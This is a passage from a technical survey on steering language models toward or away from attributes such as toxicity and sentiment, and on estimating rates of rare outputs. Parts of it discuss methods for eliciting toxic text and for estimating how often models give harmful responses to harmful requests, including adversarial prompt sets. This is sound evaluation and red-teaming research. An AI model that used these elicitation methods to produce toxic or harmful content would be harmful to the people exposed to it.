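score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

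If any of a text's ratings is 0, its score is 0. A collapsed text rated 2, 2 and 0 therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The ratings should also be combined within each text before averaging across texts, because the average for each rating can be moderate even when no single text is good. The same problem arises when measuring joint success on several attributes.

However, different results can get the same combined score. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2 whether the 2 is for the concept or for fluency, so a strongly steered but clumsy text gets the same score as a weakly steered but fluent one. The three ratings should therefore appear beside the combined score.

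Researchers can plot the share of texts that receive the target label from the classifier and also pass a fluency check, next to the ordinary success rate, at every steering strength. If the gap between the two widens as strength increases, more of the apparent successes are broken text. Fluent texts that receive the label because of misleading cues do not widen the gap, so people still have to read some of the outputs.

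### What to read by hand

A random sample shows how common a failure is. If a failure affects 10% of outputs, 30 random texts have a 96% chance of including at least one example. If readers find no failures in n texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 texts and 3% for 100. A practical minimum is to read 30 random outputs at the chosen strength, 30 at the next strength up, and the unsteered outputs for the same prompts. The outputs at the next strength up show whether the chosen strength is close to collapse.

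If people are already labelling 100 outputs to correct the classifier's count, they can also record whether each output is fluent and stays on the subject. They should judge fluency separately from the attribute, because text that repeats the same insult over and over can be toxic but not fluent. For summaries, they also need to check the facts against the article.

Rare failures are easier to find with a targeted search. About ten texts from each of these groups is a good start:

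- the highest classifier scores, where misleading cues are most likely
- the lowest and highest perplexities
- the lowest and highest distinct-2 values
- texts on which two classifiers disagree

Any estimate of the failure rate should exclude these extra texts, because researchers chose them for looking suspicious. If they reveal a new kind of failure, readers can reread the random sample and count how often it occurs there.

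## Why rare attributes are harder to elicit

In the first section, selecting among several unsteered texts worked far better for positive sentiment than for toxicity. Much of that gap arises because unsteered models write positive text fairly often and toxic text hardly ever, so there is often no toxic text to select.

### The arithmetic of a low base rate

Suppose one attribute appears in 1% of unsteered texts and another in 40%. A researcher generates n texts, and a perfect selector picks one with the attribute if there is one. If p is the base rate, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for toxicity probability. With four texts, the chance is 3.9% for the rare attribute and 87% for the common one. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 texts for the rare attribute and 6 for the common one.

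Other methods change the probabilities instead of selecting among finished texts. Suppose a method multiplies the odds of the attribute, p / (1 − p), by 20, which adds about 3 to the log-odds. This raises the common attribute from 40% to 93%, but the rare one only from 1% to 17%. Most attempts to elicit the rare attribute still fail, although its probability grew by a larger factor. Raising it from 1% to 93% would require adding about 7.2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than 1,300.

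Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far steering has moved the model from its original behaviour:

KL(Q‖P) = sum over all texts x of Q(x) × ln(Q(x) / P(x))

P(x) is the probability of text x without steering, and Q(x) is its probability with steering. The divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero if steering changes nothing. Steering that always produces an attribute diverges least from the original model when it discards all texts without the attribute and scales up the rest equally. If p is the attribute's probability without steering, each remaining text becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/p), or 4.6 nats for the rare attribute and 0.9 for the common one.

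Partial success costs less. To produce the attribute in a share s of texts, the minimum is:

s × ln(s / p) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s) / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% therefore needs at least 1.6 nats for the rare attribute, but only 0.02 for the common one.

Steering by either minimum doesn't have to damage the text. Over 50 tokens, 4.6 nats is only 0.09 nats per token, and a method that achieved the minimum would return texts that the unsteered model sometimes writes. Real methods can't select exactly those texts, so they tend to shift the output more than the minimum, and large shifts damage the text.

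### When no candidate has the attribute

The results in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* allow a check of the best-of-n formula. There, the classifier that selects the text also scores it, so selection is perfect by that classifier's standard. It labelled 0.9% of texts from the small diffusion model MDLM toxic and 10.0% positive before steering. Putting those rates into the formula gives these predictions:

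| Candidates | Toxicity, predicted | Toxicity, observed | Positive, predicted | Positive, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.9% | 34.4% | 36.7% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 11.4% | 81.5% | 79.9% |
| 64 | 43.9% | 33.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The sentiment predictions are very close. Toxicity falls short of its prediction, perhaps because the 0.9% estimate was slightly too high (0.65% would fit all three rows fairly well). The shortfall may also arise because the risk varies between prompts, and extra candidates help little on a prompt that almost never leads to toxic text.

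FK steering and particle Gibbs sampling, both described earlier, try to do better by selecting among unfinished texts. Each time FK steering selects, a candidate's expected share of the next set is proportional to a weight:

weight = exp(λ × increase in score)

Suppose λ = 10 and one of four candidates gains 0.3 on the toxicity score while the others gain nothing. Its weight is about 20 and the others each have a weight of 1, so it takes about 87% of the places in the next set. If all four gain between 0.001 and 0.002, every weight is about 1 and the method chooses among them almost at random. It then uses computing time to copy candidates that are no more promising than the ones it drops.

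The shortfall comes from the limited search rather than a weak target. If the reward is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for any other, the target raises the log-odds of toxicity by exactly λ. With unlimited candidates, a λ of 10 would make 98.5% of texts toxic even from a base rate of 0.3%. With four candidates, Singhal and colleagues reached 23.0% on MDLM, as measured by the guiding classifier.

FK steering reached 23.0% toxicity, about ten times the 2.2% from selecting among four finished texts. It selects about 50 times while the text develops, so a small early advantage can grow. Better forecasts also help, as toxicity rose to 37.0% when each estimate used 16 guesses at the finished text instead of 4.

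Dang and colleagues tested particle Gibbs sampling, which carries one text over into each new round, on MDLM with 128-token texts. They divided a fixed total of 16 candidates in four ways:

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Toxicity | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 81.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 59.0% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 15.7% | 82.7% |

When each round has two candidates, only one is new, because the other is the text kept from the previous round. One new candidate is often enough to find a text worth keeping when the target is positive sentiment, but usually not when it is toxicity. Later rounds refine what earlier rounds found, so they help little if the earlier rounds found nothing worth keeping. For toxicity, the method therefore usually does about as well as picking the best of 16 independent texts.

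### Steering with example texts

A method can avoid this search if it starts from texts that already have the attribute. ILRR, the method of Avrahami and Nachmani, uses one such example for each output. At every generation step it does the following:

1. It blanks out as much of the example as is still blank in the output, then runs both through the model.
2. It averages each text's activations over a sliding window of six tokens, which blurs individual words but keeps shared features such as tone.
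3. It moves the output's activations toward the example's by a fraction α of the difference. If an averaged value is 2 in the output and 5 in the example, an α of 0.7 adds 2.1.

In the main test, each of the 15 prompts had five examples, and each example guided four continuations of 50 tokens. Avrahami and Nachmani repeated this with three random seeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the examples, and they kept only those that clearly showed the attribute. The table gives the share of outputs that a classifier labelled as the target:

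| Method | MDLM, toxic | MDLM, positive | LLaDA, toxic | LLaDA, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.9% | 36.7% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| FK steering | 3.8% | 37.4% | 9.0% | 69.4% |
| Particle Gibbs | 1.4% | 23.8% | 8.3% | 66.6% |
| ILRR, low strength | 4.7% | 43.4% | 45.4% | 97.7% |
| ILRR, medium strength | 9.4% | 51.3% | 60.7% | 98.8% |
| ILRR, high strength | 15.9% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 100.0% |

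ILRR also led on 512-token texts from MDLM, with 12.1% toxicity and 58.4% positive sentiment, against 3.0% and 26.0% for the best rivals.

The comparison favours ILRR because ILRR takes the attribute from an example, while the other methods use no examples and depend on the model producing the attribute by chance. A fairer baseline would put the same examples in the prompt. Copying does not seem to explain the result, at least for sentiment on LLaDA, where the outputs shared few four-token sequences with their examples even at the highest steering strength.

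Avrahami and Nachmani took the scores for competing methods from Dang and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the methods. Unsteered LLaDA wrote positive text about 30% of the time in their own runs but 18.6% of the time in Dang and colleagues' runs, so the two sets of results had different baselines. This difference could explain part of ILRR's lead on sentiment, but not its lead on toxicity (71.2% against 9.0%).

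The competing methods also had very little computing time. On MDLM, the budget allowed FK steering and particle Gibbs only two candidates each. For a second version of FK steering, which the table leaves out, the budget was too small for even two, and its scores of 0.8% and 10.0% are practically those of the unsteered model. With four times the budget, particle Gibbs reached 91.1% toxicity on MDLM, far above ILRR's 15.9%. On LLaDA it reached 48.3%, still below ILRR's best, although ILRR used only half the original budget there. The scoring favours the competing methods because the same classifier had also guided them, whereas ILRR never used it for steering.

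ILRR's results also show how much of the gap between toxicity and sentiment comes from the starting point. The unsteered rates below are approximate, because the paper gives them as ranges of classifier scores:

| Model and strength | Attribute | Unsteered | Steered | Push in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, high | Toxicity | 0.6% | 15.9% | 3.4 |
| MDLM, high | Positive sentiment | 5.5% | 65.2% | 3.5 |
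| LLaDA, low | Toxicity | 0.1% | 45.4% | 6.7 |
| LLaDA, low | Positive sentiment | 30% | 97.7% | 4.6 |

On MDLM, ILRR pushed both attributes almost equally hard, and their success rates differ by about 49 points almost entirely because their base rates differ. On LLaDA, it seems to have pushed toxicity harder than sentiment, but this result is shaky because the unsteered toxicity rate of 0.1% is a single text out of 900. With Dang and colleagues' estimate of 0.8% for unsteered LLaDA, the push for toxicity is also 4.6.

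### Suppressing and inducing toxicity

A low base rate makes an attribute look hard to elicit and easy to suppress. If 1% of unsteered texts are toxic, a method that does nothing succeeds 99% of the time at suppressing toxicity and 1% of the time at eliciting it.

An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, tested both directions on instruction-tuned diffusion models. Their method scores each token by how much more common it is in texts with the attribute than in texts without it. At every step, it multiplies each token's score by a strength setting and adds the result to that token's logit at every blank position. With a strength of 0.7, a token that scores 4 has its probability relative to a token that scores zero multiplied by e^2.8, or about 16. The effect can build up because the model fills in the positions it is most confident about first, then chooses the remaining words to fit them.

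They compared this method with an instruction in the prompt and with activation steering, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API supplied the average toxicity scores:

| Method | Accuracy, toxic target | Accuracy, non-toxic target | Average score, toxic target | Average score, non-toxic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30.0% | 83.0% | 0.393 | 0.124 |
| Activation steering | 3.5% | 80.0% | 0.184 | 0.201 |
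| DLM-SWAI | 15.4% | 92.5% | 0.244 | 0.146 |

An and Han conclude that steering suppresses toxicity better than it induces it, probably because safety training counteracts steering toward toxicity. However, a model that wrote toxic text 10% of the time regardless of the target would score 10% on the toxic target and 90% on the non-toxic one. DLM-SWAI's results are close to this. Its outputs were toxic 15.4% of the time when steered toward toxicity and 7.5% when steered away from it, a difference of only about 8 points.

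Activation steering appears to have had the opposite of its intended effect, with 3.5% of outputs toxic when the target was toxic and 20% when it was non-toxic. Its 80% accuracy on the non-toxic target is therefore not evidence that it suppressed toxicity. Comparing elicitation with suppression requires the toxicity rate of unsteered text on the same prompts, which the table doesn't include. If that rate were 10%, DLM-SWAI would have raised the log-odds of toxicity by 0.5 when eliciting it and lowered them by 0.3 when suppressing it, so elicitation would have had the larger effect.

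ILRR's results on LLaDA are consistent with this. Avrahami and Nachmani tested suppression on the 791 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. At low strength, ILRR reduced toxicity from 40.9% to 10.7%, a drop of about 1.8 in log-odds. Elicitation at the same strength raised the log-odds by at least 4.6. The two tests were not equally hard, because the suppression test reused 20 general examples for all prompts, and the prompts themselves made toxic output more likely. Still, the results don't support the idea that toxicity is easier to remove than to add after accounting for the base rate.

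### Three causes of rarity

An attribute can be rare because the model saw few examples of it in training, because later safety training discouraged it, or because the prompts don't call for it. All three lower the base rate, but they may affect steering differently.

Scarce training text can make an attribute harder to steer. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained small language models on data with 0% to 20% of posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board with a lot of toxic content. Without steering, models trained on a larger share of 4chan data were more toxic. But steering away from toxicity worked best on the model trained with 10% 4chan data, which ended up less toxic than a steered model trained on clean data.

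A plausible explanation is that a model needs examples of toxicity to form a clear internal representation of it, and that activation steering needs such a representation to work. If so, an attribute that is rare in the training data would be harder to elicit because the model would express it less before steering and because steering would have a weaker effect. The experiment tested only suppression, so the claim that steering would be weaker for elicitation is a guess.

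Braun and colleagues suggest that safety training made toxicity hard to elicit when they steered summaries of news articles. On a small Llama model, a steering strength of 1 moved average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.20 but left average toxicity at 0.00. An instruction encouraging toxicity raised it only to 0.01. However, summaries of news articles are seldom abusive, so toxicity might have stayed near zero even without safety training.

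They also found that on another Llama model, moderate steering strengths greatly increased toxicity only when combined with an instruction. This pattern could arise without any special interaction between the two methods, if their effects simply add in log-odds. For example, if steering and the instruction each add 3 to the log-odds, either one alone raises a base rate of 0.1% to 2%, which is easy to miss on a graph, while both together raise it to 29%. An average that stays near zero is therefore weak evidence that steering had no effect.

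Avrahami and Nachmani steered a version of LLaDA that had no instruction or safety training. Its toxicity rate was only about 0.1% on neutral openings but 40.9% on the 791 toxic prompts, according to the same classifier. Toxicity can therefore be rare without safety training, and changing the prompts alone can make it about as common as positive sentiment. A paper that calls an attribute rare should name the prompts as well as the model.

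### Is it really rarity?

Toxicity and positive sentiment differ in how often they occur and in how broadly they are defined. Different classifiers also measure them, with different error rates. Any of these differences could make toxicity scores lower.

The choice of classifier changes the numbers, as the results from Singhal and colleagues' two toxicity classifiers show, but missed toxicity is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if ILRR's classifier missed half of all toxic texts and never flagged a non-toxic one, the true rate of toxic texts on MDLM would be about 32%, half the measured rate for positive sentiment.

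The effect of an attribute's definition is hard to separate from the effect of its frequency, because a broader definition makes the attribute more common. One partial check is to make positive sentiment rarer by counting only texts that score above 0.8. In ILRR's 512-token test, the share of such texts rose from 1.4% without steering to 8.6% at the highest strength. The share scoring above 0.8 for toxicity rose from 0.7% to 8.7%, so the large gap between the two attributes disappears when both are rare.

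On 50-token texts from MDLM, the gap between positive sentiment and toxicity narrows but remains. Positive sentiment rose from 1.9% to 36.6% and toxicity from 0.4% to 15.0%, increases of 3.4 and 3.8 in log-odds. These similar increases support the base-rate explanation, though a score above 0.8 may reflect the classifier's certainty rather than a rarer kind of text.

Attributes also differ in how strongly individual words signal them. An and Han steered text toward three reading levels, using the same news articles rewritten at each level. The elementary level was the easiest to produce and had 206 tokens with a distinctiveness score above 2, while the intermediate level had only 4. Human annotators recognised 92% of the elementary texts but only 57% of the intermediate ones. The levels were about equally common in the collection, so word cues probably matter independently of how common an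 attribute is, at least for a method that works through words.

Cues do not fully explain the difficulty either. Impolite requests had 193 cue tokens and polite ones 158, yet politeness was easier to elicit. The models may write more polite text by default, but An and Han's accuracy figures don't include the unsteered rates needed to check this.

### How to isolate frequency

The cleanest test would change only the base rate and keep the attribute, classifier, method and steering strength the same. Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiment with DExperts comes close. Steering raised the share of positive outputs on neutral prompts from 50.0% to 94.5%, an increase of 2.8 in log-odds, but the same steering reached only 36.4% on negative prompts.

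If steering pushed equally hard in both cases, the true base rate on the negative prompts was about 3%. This is plausible because the reported 0% apparently came from the same continuations that Liu and colleagues used to select those prompts. The low base rate alone could therefore explain the lower success rate. Measuring the base rate on new unsteered continuations of those prompts would test this.

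A fuller version of the experiment would sort prompts into groups with different base rates, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%, using one set of unsteered continuations to form the groups and another to measure their rates. If steering raises the log-odds by the same amount in every group, the low base rate alone explains why steering succeeds less often for rare attributes. If the increase shrinks as the base rate falls, rarity also makes steering weaker.

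To study the effect of scarce training text, researchers could train two small models on the same harmless topics in different proportions. In one model's data, 40% of texts would be about sport and 1% about cooking, and the other model's data would reverse these shares. Comparing the same topic across the two models would cancel out differences between topics in definition, classifier and word cues. Researchers could then use prompts that give both models the same base rate for a topic to test whether scarcity weakens the steering effect as well as lowering the base rate.

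Comparing the same model before and after safety training, on the same prompts and at the same steering strength, shows whether the training made it more resistant to steering. Suppose toxicity starts at 1% before safety training and 0.1% after it, and steering raises these rates to 17% and 2%. Steering adds about 3 to the log-odds of toxicity in both cases, so the training lowered the starting rate without making the model more resistant. If steering had left the second rate at 0.1%, the training would also have blocked the steering. Telling 2% from 0.1% takes many outputs and a classifier with very few false positives.

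## Estimating success when the attribute is rare

When an attribute appears in about 1% of outputs, a classifier's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, and even a large sample contains few real cases to count. Both problems are mild for positive sentiment and severe for toxicity.

### False alarms at a low base rate

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the outputs that have an attribute and wrongly flags 2% of those that lack it. The error formula used earlier to correct classifier counts gives:

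| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 40% | 37.2% | 97% |
| 70% | 63.6% | 99% |

At a true rate of 1%, 1,000 outputs contain 10 real cases, and the classifier flags 9 of them. It also flags about 20 of the other 990, so only 9 of its about 29 flags are correct.

If steering raises the true rate from 1% to 5%, a fivefold increase, the measured rate rises only 2.2-fold. If it raises the true rate from 40% to 70%, the measured rate rises 1.71-fold, close to the true increase of 1.75-fold.

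Correcting the measured rate requires a very accurate estimate of the false positive rate. If the false positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, a measured rate of 2.9% corresponds to a true rate between about 2% and slightly below zero. With the same uncertainty, the corrected rate for the common attribute ranges only from 39% to 41%. Estimating a 2% false positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human labels on outputs without the attribute.

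For rare attributes, it is usually better to use a stricter threshold, which misses more true cases but produces fewer false positives. The threshold recommended in earlier sections, which maximizes the gap between the true and false positive rates, suits common attributes. If a stricter threshold lowers the true positive rate to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, the measured rate rises from 0.7% to 3.1% with steering. This 4.4-fold increase is much closer to the true increase.

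### When most flagged outputs are harmless

The share of flags that are correct falls as toxicity gets rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. With the error rates above, cutting toxicity from 5% to 0.5% would lower that share from 70% to 18%.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found this pattern in real outputs. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by removing training documents that Perspective API scored as toxic, rejecting toxic outputs with a second classifier, and steering with PPLM. On non-toxic prompts, the standard model had a 44% chance of producing at least one toxic output among 25 continuations. With all three methods and the strictest training filter, the chance was 1%.

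People then judged a sample of the outputs and found that, after strong detoxification, most of those Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. One false positive, a description of a beer flavoured with fennel pollen, scored 0.90. Mentions of minority identities often caused these errors. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged outputs and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged outputs and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear.

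Detoxification did work, since average human toxicity ratings also fell, and they ranked the methods in roughly the same order as Perspective did. Perspective was still useful for telling a toxic model from a much less toxic one, but once most of its remaining flags were mistakes, further reductions in its score were weak evidence of lower toxicity.

### Too few positives to count

Small samples would be a problem even with a perfect classifier. At a true rate of 1%, 300 outputs contain about 3 positives, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Even if none of the 300 outputs are positive, the true rate could still be about 1%. If steering raises the count from 3 to 15 positives in another 300 outputs, the best estimate is a fivefold gain, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 17-fold.

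The precision of an estimated success rate depends mainly on the number of positives. When the attribute is rare, researchers need about 100 positives to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, which means about 10,000 outputs at a rate of 1%. At a rate of 40%, about 150 outputs are enough.

Having people label 10,000 outputs is expensive, even though generating and classifying them is cheap. If 1% of outputs have the attribute, a random sample of 100 human-labeled outputs contains one positive on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. With a single positive, the classifier's estimated true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%. Estimating a true positive rate of 90% to within 10 points takes about 35 positives, or 3,500 randomly sampled labels.

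Welbl and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared dialects. After they filtered the training data, Perspective detected more toxicity following prompts in African-American English than following prompts in White-aligned English. Human ratings of 100 outputs per dialect averaged 0.02 and 0.04, which the researchers took as a sign of similar toxicity. But the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, so the ratings are too imprecise to confirm or rule out the difference Perspective detected.

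In a more recent example, an animal-drawing test by Saaro and colleagues, people found 5 successes in 100 images from the generator Stable Cascade. Two object detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR, counted 1,006 and 918 successes in all 10,000 images, or about 10% and 9%. The researchers concluded that the detectors overestimated success.

Their labelled sample suggests otherwise. DETR found 4 of the 5 successes and raised no false alarms, so it undercounted slightly. It accepted only 4% of the labelled images but 9% of all images, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too few successes. If the true positive rate is 4 in 5, the corrected success rate is 11.5%. But with only 5 successes to measure it on, the true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, which puts the corrected success rate anywhere from 9% to 33%, even assuming no false alarms.

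### Labelling where the positives are

Researchers can get far more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily from the high-scoring outputs and then reweighting, a method called stratified sampling. Imagine 10,000 steered outputs, of which 100 are truly toxic, and a budget of 300 human labels:

| Classifier score | Outputs | Labelled | Toxic among labelled | Estimated toxic outputs |
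|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 288 | 120 | 38 | 91 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 712 | 60 | 1 | 12 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,000 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 39 | 103 |

The plan has four steps:

1. Sort the outputs into groups by classifier score.
2. Label a random sample from each group, without showing the annotators the scores.
3. Multiply the toxic share in each sample by the size of its group. In the top group, 38/120 × 288 ≈ 91.
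4. Add the results and divide by the total number of outputs. Here 103 in 10,000 gives an estimated rate of 1.03%.

This sample of 300 contains 39 toxic outputs, whereas a random sample would have contained about 3. Reweighting is essential because 13% of the sample is toxic, compared with about 1% of all outputs. The best allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, which is roughly the split in the table. This split reduces the typical margin of error from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.4. Random sampling would need eight times as many labels to do the same.

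The lowest group is the main source of uncertainty. If none of the 120 outputs sampled from it are toxic, its toxicity rate could still be as high as 2.5%, which would mean 225 missed outputs, more than double the total estimate. Ruling out even 10 misses among the group's 9,000 outputs would take about 2,700 labels. A modest sample can therefore reveal a classifier that misses many toxic outputs, such as one that fails to detect polite contempt, but not one that misses only a few scattered outputs.

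One solution is to estimate the true positive rate on prompts that invite toxicity, where toxic outputs are common. If people find 40 toxic outputs there and the classifier detects 36 of them, its true positive rate is about 90%. Dividing the estimated 91 toxic outputs in the table's top group by 0.9 gives about 101 in total. This assumes that the classifier detects toxicity equally well on both kinds of prompt, which may be false if prompts that invite toxicity produce more blatant insults. But the estimate is fairly insensitive to such errors, since a true positive rate of 80% would raise it only to about 114. An LLM judge with a broad definition of toxicity can also search the low-scoring outputs for possible cases, which people then check.

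Welbl and colleagues used a similar design, sampling 300 outputs per model and reweighting the ratings. They took 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% of the sample from four score bands, ordered from lowest to highest. To protect the annotators, they limited outputs scoring above 0.5 to at most 30% of the sample. Even so, 62% of annotators reported at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. For the model with all three detoxification methods, only 3 outputs were available in the highest band. Stratified sampling can only draw on outputs the model has already produced, so researchers have to generate more when there are too few positives.

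### Prompts that invite the attribute

Changing the prompts can raise the base rate far more than changing the sampling. Gehman and colleagues designed RealToxicityPrompts to do this. As Pozzobon and colleagues describe, its 100,000 sentences come in equal numbers from four ranges of Perspective score, so half originally scored 0.5 or more. Only 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents score that high. Gehman and colleagues then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation.

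Even the prompts labelled non-toxic are therefore unusual. About 50,000 of the sentences were toxic but only about 22,000 of the prompts were, so at least 28,000 non-toxic prompts are the openings of sentences that turned toxic later. Welbl and colleagues' results show the effect on their standard model:

| Prompt | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Implied rate per continuation |
|---|---|---|
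| None | 16% | 0.7% |
| Non-toxic | 44% | 2.3% |
| Toxic | 87% | 7.8% |

The last column assumes that all prompts of one kind are equally risky, so the true averages may be higher.

Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a prompt set from 2024, is designed to draw toxic answers from chat models. Tallini and colleagues measured toxicity levels of 0.13 to 0.24 for three unsteered chat models on these prompts. If a fifth of outputs are toxic, a sample of 300 contains 60 positives instead of 3, which makes two methods much easier to compare.

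However, a result on TET measures how a model responds to hostile or manipulative prompts, which may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A method that suppresses toxicity by making the model refuse suspicious requests could do very well on TET without preventing the rare insult in an ordinary conversation. When the goal is to elicit toxicity, a method may only amplify hostility already in the prompt.

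To convert a TET score into an overall toxicity rate for ordinary use, researchers need to know how often each kind of prompt occurs. Suppose 1% of users' prompts invite toxicity and 20% of the responses to them are toxic, as are 0.1% of the responses to all other prompts. The overall rate is 1% × 20% + 99% × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. Halving the rate only for prompts that invite toxicity would lower the overall rate to about 0.2%, a reduction of one third.

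### Estimating rates too low to sample

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical when the attribute appears in 1 in 10,000 responses or fewer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests and scored them with an automatic judge. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

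These results depend on the judge having an extremely low false positive rate. If it wrongly flagged just 1 response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if none did. The judge flagged a response for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo, so if errors were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's responses. The same error rate on Llama would explain about 18% of requests, far fewer than the 74% observed. But the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's responses than on Olmo's.

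**Importance sampling** reduces the number of samples by using steering as a measuring tool. Angell and colleagues use activation steering to make harmful text more common, then weight each output to undo the effect of steering:

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over k outputs of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge flags output x and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the output's probability under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the steered model. Each flagged output is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), so one that steering made 1,000 times as likely counts as one thousandth of a case. If the judge flags 200 of 500 steered outputs and the flagged outputs have an average weight of 0.0005, the estimated rate for the original model is 200 × 0.0005 / 500, or 2 in 10,000.

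The estimate becomes unreliable if a few outputs have enormous weights. To prevent this, the researchers mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or steer only the first part of each response. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Both sets of estimates used the same judge, so the match confirms the sampling method but doesn't show that the judge's labels are correct.

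In steering research, this technique is most useful for measuring the unsteered base rate, because steered successes are usually common enough to count directly.

**Weighted ensemble sampling** needs no steered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) propose the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The original model writes many texts in parallel, all starting with equal weight. At intervals, the program groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem, from the model's activations, to reach the target. It copies texts in sparsely filled groups, removes some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, one unfinished text with a weight of 0.01 might become 20 copies, each with a weight of 0.0005. If 3 of them end up toxic, they add 0.0015 to the estimated rate.

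FK steering also copies promising unfinished texts, but it does so to produce toxic text, while the weights here let researchers estimate how often the original model would produce it. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Researchers can also reuse the saved texts and weights with another threshold or classifier, which helps when a classifier becomes unavailable.

Estimating the probability of a rare single token avoids classifier error. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton tested very small models, with one, two or four layers, on tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They found the true rates by running about 4 billion inputs, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the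 model.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger a rare token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The best extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n inputs yield n² artificial activations. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

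Importance sampling does less well in a newer test. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the method often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using known true rates, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts as independent.

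Parulekar and Liu's alternative divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of activations pass the first level, and 10% of those remaining pass each later level, the probability of passing five levels is 1 in 100,000. This method was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate.

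**Forecasting from the riskiest prompts** predicts what will happen when a model answers far more prompts than anyone tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's probability of causing a behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase. The forecast for the riskiest prompt is then about 10⁻⁴·⁵ among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻³·⁴ among 100,000.

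When 100 to 1,000 test prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the test prompts, so they may fail when users change their tactics.

Much of this study counts a behaviour as present if the model produces a fixed sentence or a keyword, such as "bleach" to detect instructions for making chlorine gas. But a refusal that warns never to mix bleach with other cleaners also contains the keyword. Extrapolating from the ten highest probabilities can make such errors worse, since prompts that often produce false positives are likely to be among the ten.

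**Twisted sequential Monte Carlo** comes with a check on its own accuracy. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, define a target distribution by multiplying the original model's probability for each text by a function φ, such as a classifier's output:

target(x) = P(x) × φ(x) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If φ is 1 for texts that the classifier flags and 0 for all others, Z equals the measured rate for the original model. If φ is the classifier's score, Z is the mean score. The method estimates Z with a procedure that copies some unfinished texts and drops others, guided by learned functions that predict how each will turn out.

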